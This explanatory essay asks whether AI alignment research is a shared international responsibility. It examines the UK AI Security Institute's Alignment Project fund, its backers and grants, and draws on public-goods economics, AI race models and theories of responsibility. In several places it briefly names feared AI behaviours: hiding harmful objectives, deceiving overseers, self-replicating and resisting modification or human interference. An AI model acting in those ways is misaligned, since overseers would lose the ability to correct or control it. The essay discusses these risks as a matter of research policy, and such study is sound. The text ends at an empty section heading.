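# Whether AI alignment is a shared international responsibility of governments, companies and funders

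## The claim and the terms it uses

In a press release on 30 July 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government said that people in government, industry, academia and philanthropy around the world increasingly agree that AI alignment is one of today's most urgent technical problems and that expanding the research field is a "shared international responsibility". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably act as intended, including when they become more capable than today's. The government was announcing the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, leads the project.

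On the project's website, the UK AI Security Institute uses almost the same sentence but calls expanding the field a "shared international priority" instead of a shared responsibility. That version of the site lists OpenAI and Microsoft, which both joined in February 2026, among the backers. The government's announcement that they had joined, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, repeats the claim of a "growing global consensus" that alignment is urgent, but does not mention the four sectors or the shared responsibility.

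The change may mean little. The government gave no reason for it, and a press officer may simply have shortened a paragraph. In the same month Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, still wrote of "shared responsibility and international cooperation" in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But Narayan was writing about AI as a whole, and a shared responsibility that broad doesn't commit anyone to expanding alignment research.

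A priority, an interest and a responsibility bind people to different degrees. Suppose a flood wall would protect several villages. A village that puts the wall at the top of its spending list has made it a priority, and can reorder the list next year without wronging anyone. A village that would save money by having the wall has an interest in it for as long as the savings exceed the cost. A village that dug the channel that causes the floods, or promised to pay a third of the cost, has a responsibility, and the others can hold it to account even if paying has become inconvenient.

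Scientists who want rival companies and countries to cooperate often argue that cooperation is in their interest. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, call research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest". They compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales and still share safety information. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which is about where one would expect an argument from interest to fail, because sharing starts to put the sharer at a disadvantage.

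### What alignment means

An AI system can follow its instructions and still defeat their purpose. For example, a news website wants its readers to be well informed. Nobody can measure that directly, so the engineers train a program to pick the headlines that get the most clicks. Alarming and misleading headlines turn out to get the most, so the program fills the page with them, and readers end up knowing less than before. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification, meaning that the objective developers write down is an imperfect stand-in for the one they had in mind.

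The example is less clear if the website's owners only wanted clicks and never cared about informing anyone. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that critics call recommendation systems misaligned even when they work as their designers wished, because the systems damage social values such as truthfulness. "As intended" therefore leaves open whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues' glossary allows several answers, including developers, users, specific communities and society as a whole.

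Jha and colleagues find that people use "alignment" for three ideals. Task reliability means an AI does what people want, for instance by following instructions and not making up facts. Social judiciousness concerns whether systems in use create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Takeover avoidance concerns future systems that might pursue harmful objectives, hide them, and resist human interference once they are able to.

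All of these ideals appear in the July press release. The government wanted AI to "behave as designed". Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, spoke of alignment with human values. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, warned of highly capable systems acting beyond our ability to control them.

Jha and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict. A researcher who worries about misinformation will want models that make fewer factual errors, but one who worries about takeover may object to that work because it makes models more competent without making their objectives safer. If they are right, two people can agree that alignment is urgent and still disagree about which projects to fund. Appealing to "human values" does little to settle such disagreements, because researchers on value alignment rarely try to define values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026)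 makes this criticism in a discussion that mentions the Alignment Project.

The fund's scope is narrower than the press release's. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks applicants to work on how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions endangering collective security, or on how to stop such actions when a system does attempt them. Many researchers would class the second question as control rather than alignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes the two: a misaligned system pursues unintended objectives, but people might still control it if their safeguards are good enough. Whether safeguards can be good enough for very capable systems is disputed.

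Both questions relate to loss of control, which is when people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Misalignment is one possible cause. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also lists deception, self-replication and resistance to modification.

### Safety, security and ethics

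AI safety is a broader idea than alignment. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. A model that faithfully helps its user build a weapon is aligned with that user but unsafe.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment is not a part of safety, though many people in the field talk as if it were. In engineering, requirements for what a system should do are separate from safety requirements, and a system can do what its makers intended and still hurt people. On this view, treating alignment as safety lets developers declare a product safe because it does what they meant it to do. The objection has force where alignment means only task reliability, but less where the intentions that count include the public's.

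Security has a narrow technical sense and a wider political one. Technically, a system is secure if it withstands interference such as cyberattacks or the theft of its code. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) says that safety addresses unintentional failures and security addresses deliberate attacks. It also notes that technical and policy writers often use the terms interchangeably.

In its political sense, "security" means national security, as it does in AISI's name. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* and focused it on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Official vocabulary has kept moving in that direction. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers standards, information-sharing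 and joint testing but does not use the word "alignment", although both governments' institutes back the Alignment Project.

AI ethics deals with issues such as bias, discrimination and fairness. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats ethics and safety as separate bodies of research, and places misaligned goals and loss of control under safety. The UK government made a similar distinction when it renamed its AI Safety Institute and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from experts including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

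The distinction is hard to maintain if alignment means acting on human values, because a model that treats people unfairly isn't doing that either. In practice, the "field" to be expanded in the July sentence is research on preventing dangerous behaviour by advanced systems. Someone who studies biased hiring software could fairly claim to work on alignment but find little to apply for under the fund's two questions.

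### The four kinds of actor

Governments can pay for research that no company would profit from, test models through bodies such as AISI, and pass laws. Companies have the most advanced models, the computing power to experiment on them, and many of the specialists. Universities bring in other disciplines, train new researchers, and can check companies' work without having a product to sell. Philanthropic funders can back uncertain early work without showing a profit or answering to voters.

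No government, company or funder has everything the work requires. When OpenAI joined the fund, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at the company, said the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Governments, in turn, depend on companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

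The four labels fit the Alignment Project's coalition only loosely. Anthropic both backs the fund and builds the kind of system the research is about. Some backers are venture capital firms, which are neither philanthropies nor AI companies. No university is listed as a backer, though academics take part as advisers and grant recipients. The July sentence leaves out the people whose lives AI changes but who do not build, fund or govern it.

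### Four claims in one sentence

The July sentence makes four claims: that the parties agree alignment is urgent, that the agreement spans all four sectors, that it is global, and that it creates duties that someone acts on. Any of the first three could be true without creating duties, so each claim needs its own evidence.

The best evidence of urgency would be people naming alignment specifically, ranking it above other problems when they have to choose, and spending accordingly. General alarm about AI is weaker evidence. On 23 September 2026 the heads of major AI firms asked the United Nations for regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Someone could believe that and still think the remedy lies more in law or slower development than in alignment research.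 Surveys in which researchers put other problems first would count against the claim, as would budgets in which alignment stays a small item while spending on more capable systems grows.

The coalition's list of partners is weak evidence that the sectors agree, because organisations that disagreed would not have joined. The Singapore agenda had a broad group of contributors from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society, but they had also chosen to take part, by attending a conference on AI safety. Agreement from people with nothing to gain from the fund would be stronger evidence. The claim would be weaker if a sector were openly split, with some leading companies or academics rejecting the whole problem, or if one small group of donors turned out to fund most of those who express agreement.

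Agreement can be "global" without being unanimous. A fair standard would require agreement from the states where companies build frontier AI, above all the United States and China, and from states with little computing power, funding or specialist staff. The coalition falls well short of this standard because its government backers come from Britain, Canada and Australia. Governments outside the coalition may still agree with it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that the launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding. Leaders from 20 countries, including Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the president of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The published list had nobody from the United States, China or the United Kingdom, and the text concerns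 testing and oversight and doesn't mention alignment research.

The claim about duties is the hardest to support. Evidence for it would be a text that specifies what a particular party must do and by when, or a party that keeps paying after its own interest has faded. In their call, the leaders at least divide up the work. They ask companies to accept independent testing, governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution. But these are requests, with no penalty for ignoring them.

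When a promise lapses without consequence, that is evidence against the claim. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that applications for another round would open that summer. It later wrote on the project's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to run other academic grants. AISI owes somebody an explanation for the change if the fund exists to meet a duty, but was free to change its plans if the fund reflects a priority.

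Whether governments, companies and funders have any duty here depends on moral arguments about who creates the risk, who can reduce it, and who would bear the harm. People often neglect real duties, so a long record of inaction would not disprove this one. It would show only that the consensus has not made anyone act.

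## Arguments that alignment is a duty to be shared

### Why countries leave the bill to others

When a team publishes a method for aligning AI systems, a lab in Toronto can use it without leaving less for a lab in Lagos, and nobody can easily stop either lab from using it. Economists call anything with these two properties a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, note that the term fits the knowledge better than the specialists and computing power needed to produce it, which are scarce. A company can also keep its findings to itself for a while.

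People benefit from a public good whether or not they pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free-riding. Suppose a piece of research costs 10 and brings each of ten countries a benefit of 3. The total benefit is 30, so the research is worth doing. But a country that pays for it alone spends 10 to gain 3, and loses 7. If all ten split the cost, each pays 1 and gains 2 overall. Even then, a country that drops out while the other nine carry on still gets its benefit of 3 and pays nothing.

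A national government can use a tax to fund a public good. As the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Global Public Goods Cross Cutting Issues*, no higher government can tax states, so international agreements have to be worth keeping for the states that join them.

If one of the ten countries would gain 12 instead of 3, it would pay the whole cost of 10 itself and still come out 2 ahead. The countries would not need to share the cost, and the other nine would each gain 3 without paying. Barrett gives polio vaccines as a real example. Their value to the United States alone exceeded the cost of developing them, an American charity funded the research, and the whole world now uses the results. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might supply AI safety in a similar way, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly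 serve themselves.

A small coalition can also be enough to fund the research. In the first example, four countries could pay 2.5 each, for a net gain of 0.5 each. If one left, the research would end, because the remaining three would each have to pay more than the 3 they get from it. The other six countries would benefit without paying. The economic argument therefore supports the claim that somebody should pay much more strongly than the claim that everybody should.

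The example assumes that everyone knows what the research costs and what it is worth, but nobody knows either for alignment. A country acting for itself will also stop paying once further research costs more than it is worth to that country, even if other countries would still benefit from more. Funders also choose the topics. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only a tenth of global research funds went to the 90% of disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. Poor countries can free-ride on rich countries' research only where they have the same problems.

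### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public goods differ in how separate efforts combine. For some goods, the best single effort determines how much everyone gets. If one laboratory finds a vaccine, the whole world benefits, even if other laboratories fail. For other goods, the weakest effort determines this. If each village builds its own stretch of a flood wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

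Discovering an alignment method is like developing a vaccine. It takes money, talent and a decision to publish, and one country or a few funders could provide all three. It may also take many failed attempts, since nobody knows in advance which approach will work, but the people making those attempts don't have to come from all over the world.

Getting developers to use the method resembles the wall, because if even one developer doesn't adopt it, that developer's system is as dangerous as before. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts for a Chinese-led organisation, calls this the "barrel effect", in which a gap in one country's regulation could grow into a risk for all countries.

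Discovery and adoption therefore need different participants. Britain, Canada and Australia could pay for a discovery without the United States or China, but they could not get it adopted without those two countries. Adoption requires the participation of every developer able to build a dangerous system, and of a government with authority over each. A country with no such developer does not weaken adoption. More countries will matter if the ability to build powerful systems spreads.

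Theory gives some reason for hope about adoption, because when the outcome depends on the weakest effort, anyone who shirks lowers their own payoff along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people in experiments free-rode least in this situation and most when only the best effort counted. But Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, ran experiments in which groups had to reach a target without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty did most harm when the weakest contribution counted, because nobody could make up for a low contributor. AI developers face this uncertainty too, since they don't know how much safety is enough.

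The eradication of smallpox shows the risk of relying on shared interest alone. Every country had to eliminate the disease, so success depended on the country that did the least. Eradication cost about $100 million over a decade, on top of what countries already spent on controlling the disease, and has saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Yet voluntary contributions were small and slow to arrive, and about a third of the outside assistance came from contributions that the World Health Assembly made compulsory. Barrett attributes the reluctance mainly to governments failing to see how good the investment was, and that mistake would be even easier to make about alignment.

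### The ozone treaty as a test case

*Societal and technological progress* (2025) applies the free-rider problem to AI safety and suggests that solving it may require penalties for those who don't contribute. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has such penalties and is among the most successful international agreements. Ozone protection is a third type of public good, one that depends on the sum of all efforts.

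Barrett reproduces a 1988 US Environmental Protection Agency estimate of what would have happened if the United States had made the Montreal Protocol's cuts alone. It would have spent $21 billion and gained $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. The United States was like the country with a stake of 12, and it had banned ozone-depleting chemicals in aerosols before any treaty existed. But acting alone would barely have protected the ozone layer in the long run. By 2100 the world would have lost 50% of its ozone with no controls, 49% with American cuts only, and 1.2% under the treaty.

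The Montreal Protocol gave countries incentives to join. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out could lose more in trade than it saved by free-riding. The rules took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified the treaty. In 1990 the members agreed to compensate developing countries for the extra cost of complying. The treaty began with 24 countries, and according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, count equity among the main reasons for its success.

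Alignment is a harder problem than ozone depletion. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists what made the ozone problem easy: scientists agreed on the cause and the solution, industry had reasonable substitutes for the chemicals, and for most countries the benefits exceeded the costs. Researchers still disagree about how to align very capable systems, and nothing can replace those systems the way one coolant replaces another. Inspectors can measure a chemical, but they have no reliable way to measure whether a model is aligned.

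An agreement can sometimes get around the measurement problem by requiring something that is easier to check. Governments spent decades trying to limit the oil that tankers flushed into the sea, but could not enforce the limits because nobody could watch every ship. In the 1970s they began to require separate tanks for oil and ballast water, which an inspector in port can check. Barrett reports perfect compliance with this requirement. An AI agreement could require particular tests and safeguards, although a system can pass a required test and still be unsafe.

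### How competition changes the result

Unlike the parties in the examples so far, AI developers often lose when another developer succeeds, because they compete for customers and for the lead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

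A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If a team cuts its safety slightly, it wins a little more often, but it also runs a higher risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, this happens at a safety level of

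*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

where *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the range over which capability varies. A large *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.)

With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If enmity falls by half, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. The teams in the model take these risks even though all of them would rather avoid a disaster, so a shared interest in safety is not enough to make the race safe.

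The same formula also gives a reason to fund alignment research. If better methods halved the capability a team gives up for each unit of safety, the effect would be the same as doubling *μ*, and the two hostile teams would choose full safety instead of half. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend steering research toward approaches in which a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Their model also finds that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities than when no team knows anything about capabilities, which is a problem for anyone who wants rivals to be open with each other. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds the qualification that teams may relax if they discover they are far apart and may cut corners if they discover they are close. Joint projects can raise this problem by revealing how far along each partner is, though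 publishing alignment methods doesn't raise it directly.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why other industries that reward speed, such as pharmaceuticals, don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and customers make dangerous products expensive for the firms that sell them. These pressures are weaker for AI, because buyers struggle to judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

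Askell and colleagues argue that companies cooperate more easily when they trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if others cheat, gain little from cheating themselves, and would all suffer badly if everyone cheated. By these standards, publishing alignment research should be one of the easier things to ask for. A company that publishes a method loses little when its rivals publish nothing, unless the method also helps those rivals sell a better product. Delaying a release for more testing is harder to ask for, because a rival can use the delay to take the lead.

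Researchers dispute how far the race logic applies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the potential catastrophe is. The intuition is that a player has little reason to hold back if the others will go ahead regardless and a disaster would hit everyone, whoever caused it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this misjudges self-interest, because racing makes opponents more likely to race and people may overestimate the prize. Askell and colleagues observe that companies entering a market later sometimes do better, since they can copy the leader's research and see how regulators react. According to a literature review, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), papers on the subject largely agree that competition undermines safety and differ mainly on whether anyone can make cooperation credible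 and enforceable.

### Who owes the duty, and why

Having an interest in contributing doesn't create a duty to contribute. The free-rider among the ten countries has benefited, but whether it acted wrongly depends on what the duty is based on.

The most familiar argument is that whoever puts others in danger should remove the danger or pay for its removal. For alignment, this duty falls first on frontier companies, then on the investors and governments that back them. It matters especially where the victims have no other way to influence the company. Askell and colleagues give the example of future generations, who can't penalise a company operating today. But this argument gives no reason for a charitable foundation, or a country with no AI industry, to pay.

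Being able to help can also create a duty. A passer-by who can easily pull a drowning child out of a pond ought to do so, no matter who caused the danger. On this basis, wealthy states, universities and foundations would all have some duty to help with alignment. But they could also help with many other problems. A foundation that can fund alignment research can also fund malaria nets, so it has a duty to fund alignment only if that is among the best uses of its money. The argument from ability therefore works only if alignment is unusually urgent.

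A third view is that those who benefit should pay. If this means people who profit from AI, the duty falls on much the same companies and investors as under the argument from causing the risk, and less-resourced states would owe little. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) says that most developing countries lack the means to build, govern and benefit from AI, and risk becoming dependent on foreign systems.

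If the duty falls on those who benefit from alignment research, nearly everyone owes a share, and free-riding is a kind of unfairness. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this sort of reasoning, arguing that people can't put others in their debt by giving them something they never asked for. The objection is strong for public goods because nobody can decline them. It is weaker against a government that has publicly called for the research, or a company that builds the results into its products.

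The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offered a broader account of shared responsibility, using sweatshops as her main example. Factory owners may be to blame for dangerous conditions, but they work under pressure from retailers, who respond to shoppers looking for cheap clothes. Young argued that everyone who takes part in such a process shares responsibility for changing it, including people who have broken no rule and deserve no blame. How much each should do depends on their power, their gains from the process, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others.

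Young's account of responsibility is the closest philosophical match to the idea of a shared international responsibility. It would cover AI companies, their investors, governments that buy their products, and ordinary users. It also includes the victims, because Young thought they had an interest in change and knew things that others did not. Affected publics would meet that responsibility more through political pressure than through money.

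Young was writing about injustice, however, and a technical risk is not automatically unjust. If everyone had agreed to run the risk and stood to gain from it, there might be no injustice to correct. Her account fits better if a few companies impose the risk on people who had no say and will get little in return. Someone who thinks AI's benefits will spread widely could accept Young's theory and still doubt that it applies to alignment.

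### Common but differentiated responsibilities

These grounds give different answers about who owes how much. International environmental law has a principle for combining them. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, says that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the global environment. All of them share the duty, but developed countries owe more, both because of the pressure they put on the environment (an argument from causing the problem) and because of the money and technology they command (an argument from ability). The United States accepted the text but stated that it recognised no legal obligation or liability under the principle.

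The declaration also says that states should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay action against serious harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds it unclear whether this precautionary principle requires states to act on the threat from AI or only justifies action they have chosen to take.

Several groups want to extend differentiated responsibility to AI. The World Internet Conference report proposes dividing duties by each country's level of development, technological capacity and governance experience. The leading developers would have to assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, reports that civil-society groups have asked for the same principle in international cooperation on AI. Both proposals concern general AI governance, so neither specifies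 who should pay for alignment research.

The division between developed and developing countries used in climate talks fits AI poorly. China has counted as a developing country in those talks, but its companies build some of the most capable AI models. The criteria in the World Internet Conference's report would put heavy duties on those companies, even though people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent contributed to it. A rich country without frontier AI companies is also a difficult case, because it has created little of the risk but could afford to pay a good deal toward reducing it.

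The kind of good involved also limits which obligations can differ between countries. Countries can pay unequal amounts toward discovering an alignment method, and the poorest can pay nothing, without making the discovery any less useful. But exempting a country from using the method would leave a gap in everyone's protection. The Montreal Protocol shows a way to avoid this, because developing countries agreed to give up ozone-depleting chemicals and richer ones covered the cost. For AI, the equivalent would be to hold every frontier developer to the same safety requirements but vary how much each pays to meet them.

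### Objections

Shared duties are easy to neglect. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which many officials each contribute a little to a decision and it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. The UK government's July 2025 sentence is open to this criticism because it assigns a responsibility to four sectors worldwide without specifying what any of them should do. Blomquist and colleagues have a similar worry and insist that collective responsibility must not reduce the accountability of leading developers and the most powerful states.

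The best reply is Thompson's argument that individuals should be judged by what they personally contributed. A shared duty can work the same way if someone specifies each party's share. The World Internet Conference report makes a start by assigning safety testing and certification rules to governments, safe design and disclosure to companies, and independent evaluation to research institutions. The smallpox campaign went further and set what countries should pay. Until someone specifies the shares for alignment, the objection applies to the government's sentence as written, but not to the idea of sharing responsibility.

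Another objection is that AI companies should bear the duty alone, because they create the risk, expect the profits and have the best access to the models. Drug companies pay for their own safety trials, and few people would call those trials a shared international responsibility. Making AI companies pay for alignment also gives them a reason to build less dangerous systems. If taxpayers and charities pay instead, they subsidise the companies' safety costs.

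This argument is persuasive about who should pay, but less so about who should do the work. A drug company pays for its trials, but a regulator decides whether they are good enough. AI companies can be overconfident about their own systems, as Askell and colleagues point out, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could cover. A company that spends heavily on safety may also fall behind one that doesn't. Governments therefore have duties that companies can't perform for them, such as setting rules for all competitors and checking the results, which also requires independent researchers. A fair arrangement might charge AI companies and let others decide how to spend the money.

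*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that a regulator pair up AI labs that could gain from sharing data or computing power, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the fee on alignment research. It warns that the fee must be large enough to offset the extra speed the labs gain by cooperating, or the scheme would contribute to the damage it was meant to prevent.

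Alignment research can cause the same problem without any such deal. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer in some ways and also a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward the answers that people rate highly, came partly out of alignment research and helped make chatbots a commercial success. Someone who fears the race could reasonably hold that nobody has a duty to fund more work of this kind.

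Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that publishing a method need not make teams less careful. If the method makes every team faster by the same amount, the gaps between them stay the same, and so do the safety levels they choose. But the model does not include time, so it leaves out the possibility that powerful systems arrive sooner and give governments less time to prepare.

A better reply is for funders to choose the research carefully. Companies already have a commercial reason to make models follow instructions, but less reason to pay for work that customers won't notice, such as finding out whether a model is hiding its objectives. Public and charitable money would add the most to that kind of work, and would probably speed up the race the least. Safety research can't be completely separated from research that advances AI because, as Blomquist and colleagues note, some safety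 measures may require more advanced AI.

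## The Alignment Project, a jointly funded programme

The Alignment Project is a joint effort to fund alignment research that AI companies might not fund on their own. AISI runs it from within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, called alignment research "a global public good" in City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*, which is the economic argument for sharing the cost. The project is a small test of the July 2025 claim, because its backers had to contribute money or computing power as well as make a statement.

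### How the fund works

At the launch, the UK government offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, access to up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and investment from venture capital firms. The credits let a team use Amazon's computers to run experiments that few universities could afford.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), universities and non-profits typically receive grants, while a for-profit company may receive investment in exchange for a stake in the company. Investors want a return, so venture capital will tend to go to alignment work that customers would pay for, which makes it a poor way to fund research that markets neglect. Neither the July announcement nor the one in February 2026 gave a sum for venture capital.

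AISI also assigned each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", an AISI researcher who spent a few weeks helping the team improve its plan and budget. Sponsors keep in touch with the teams that win grants, typically through a monthly call.

Some terms suit established institutions better than newcomers. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a host organisation, which ruled out most PhD students, though AISI offered to find hosts for independent researchers. The project pays monthly in arrears once a team has reported on its milestones, so the host has to cover salaries first, which a small non-profit may struggle to do. AISI said it would consider one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

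The Alignment Project's funders share an application form, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants in *How to apply* that each funder could score proposals by its own criteria and attach its own conditions. Those conditions matter for the public-good argument because research benefits everyone only if everyone can read it. Recipients own what they produce, and the project gets a free licence to use it and to let others use it. But AISI left restrictions on publication to be settled case by case, and warned that projects with venture capital might have commercial information to protect.

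### Who has paid

The Alignment Project began with over £15 million in July 2025. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced another £12 million, for a total of £27 million. AISI lists sixteen backers, including ten private organisations, most of which are American.

| Backers | Type | Base | Announced contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Public bodies | United Kingdom | No separate amounts; AISI also provides staff |
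| Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Government institute and research charity | Canada | C$1 million |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Government institute | Australia | No amount |
| OpenAI | AI company | United States | £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud company | United States | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Anthropic | AI company | United States | Computing power, no amount |
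| Microsoft | Technology company | United States | No amount |
| Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropic funders | Mostly United States | No amounts; Renaissance helps administer OpenAI's grant |
| Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | Venture capital | Safe AI Fund is in Silicon Valley | No amounts |

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money added in February. Canada's contribution is worth a little over £500,000. The announcements include no breakdown of the remaining £21 million or so among the other backers, and it is unclear from them whether the total includes Amazon's credits, so nobody outside the coalition can work out how much of the cost Britain pays. If British taxpayers provided most of the remainder, the cost would be much less evenly shared than the list of partners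 suggests.

Canada's money also stays in Canada. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that the government described its C$1 million pledge as a contribution to the British-led project. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the money supports four projects by researchers in Toronto and Alberta, which CIFAR also counts among the sixteen in its own safety programme. Each project receives C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for a year, with a possible second year. Funding all four costs C$660,000 for one year and would cost C$1.32 million for two, more than Canada pledged.

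Britain has spent some of its money abroad. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced a DSIT grant that funds five full-time researchers for two years. The difference between Britain and Canada matters little to the rest of the world if all the teams publish. But Canada's grants look much like an ordinary national research programme with an international label, and a government could make such grants without accepting any duty to other countries.

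Australia's part is harder to assess because the *About us* page of its AI Safety Institute describes joint tests with other countries and agreements with AI companies, but does not mention the Alignment Project. The institute may have left out a small contribution.

Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called the project's £27 million a "rounding error" beside what companies are investing in more capable AI. It is also less than half the £59 million that ARIA, one of the backers, has put into its own Safeguarded AI programme, as Transformer noted at the launch.

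The fund shows that competitors can pay for the same alignment research, since OpenAI and Anthropic are direct rivals, as are Microsoft and Amazon in cloud computing. We can't tell how many others share the members' view, because AISI has announced who joined but not whom it asked. If AISI approached twenty governments and only Canada and Australia agreed, the coalition would be evidence against a global consensus. If it approached only those two, both close allies of Britain, their agreement would tell us very little about what others think.

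### The first round

Researchers had six weeks to apply, from 30 July to 10 September 2025. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and 60 won funding, which is about one in thirteen of those who applied. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average award would be about £450,000.

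These applications are in some ways better evidence of international interest than the list of backers, since AISI didn't choose who applied. But money attracts applications, and AISI deliberately invited people who were new to the subject. A statistician who studies rare failures in other systems, for example, could reasonably apply to study them in AI. The response shows that researchers in many countries will work on alignment if someone pays them, but not whether they consider it more urgent than their other work.

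The UK government said the winners were in only eight countries, but its announcement did not name the countries. Recipients include teams in the United States, Canada and Germany. Institutions that applied from the other 34 countries won nothing. Without the number of applications from each country, it is impossible to tell whether their proposals were weaker, whether they sent very few, or whether the process favoured institutions that AISI already knew.

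AISI required each proposal to be relevant, feasible, innovative and of practical use, and to come from a team likely to deliver it. It also warned that applicants who could not show they had delivered research before were less likely to succeed. Favouring applicants with a track record is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but it makes it harder for a fund to bring new people into a field.

### What the researchers are studying

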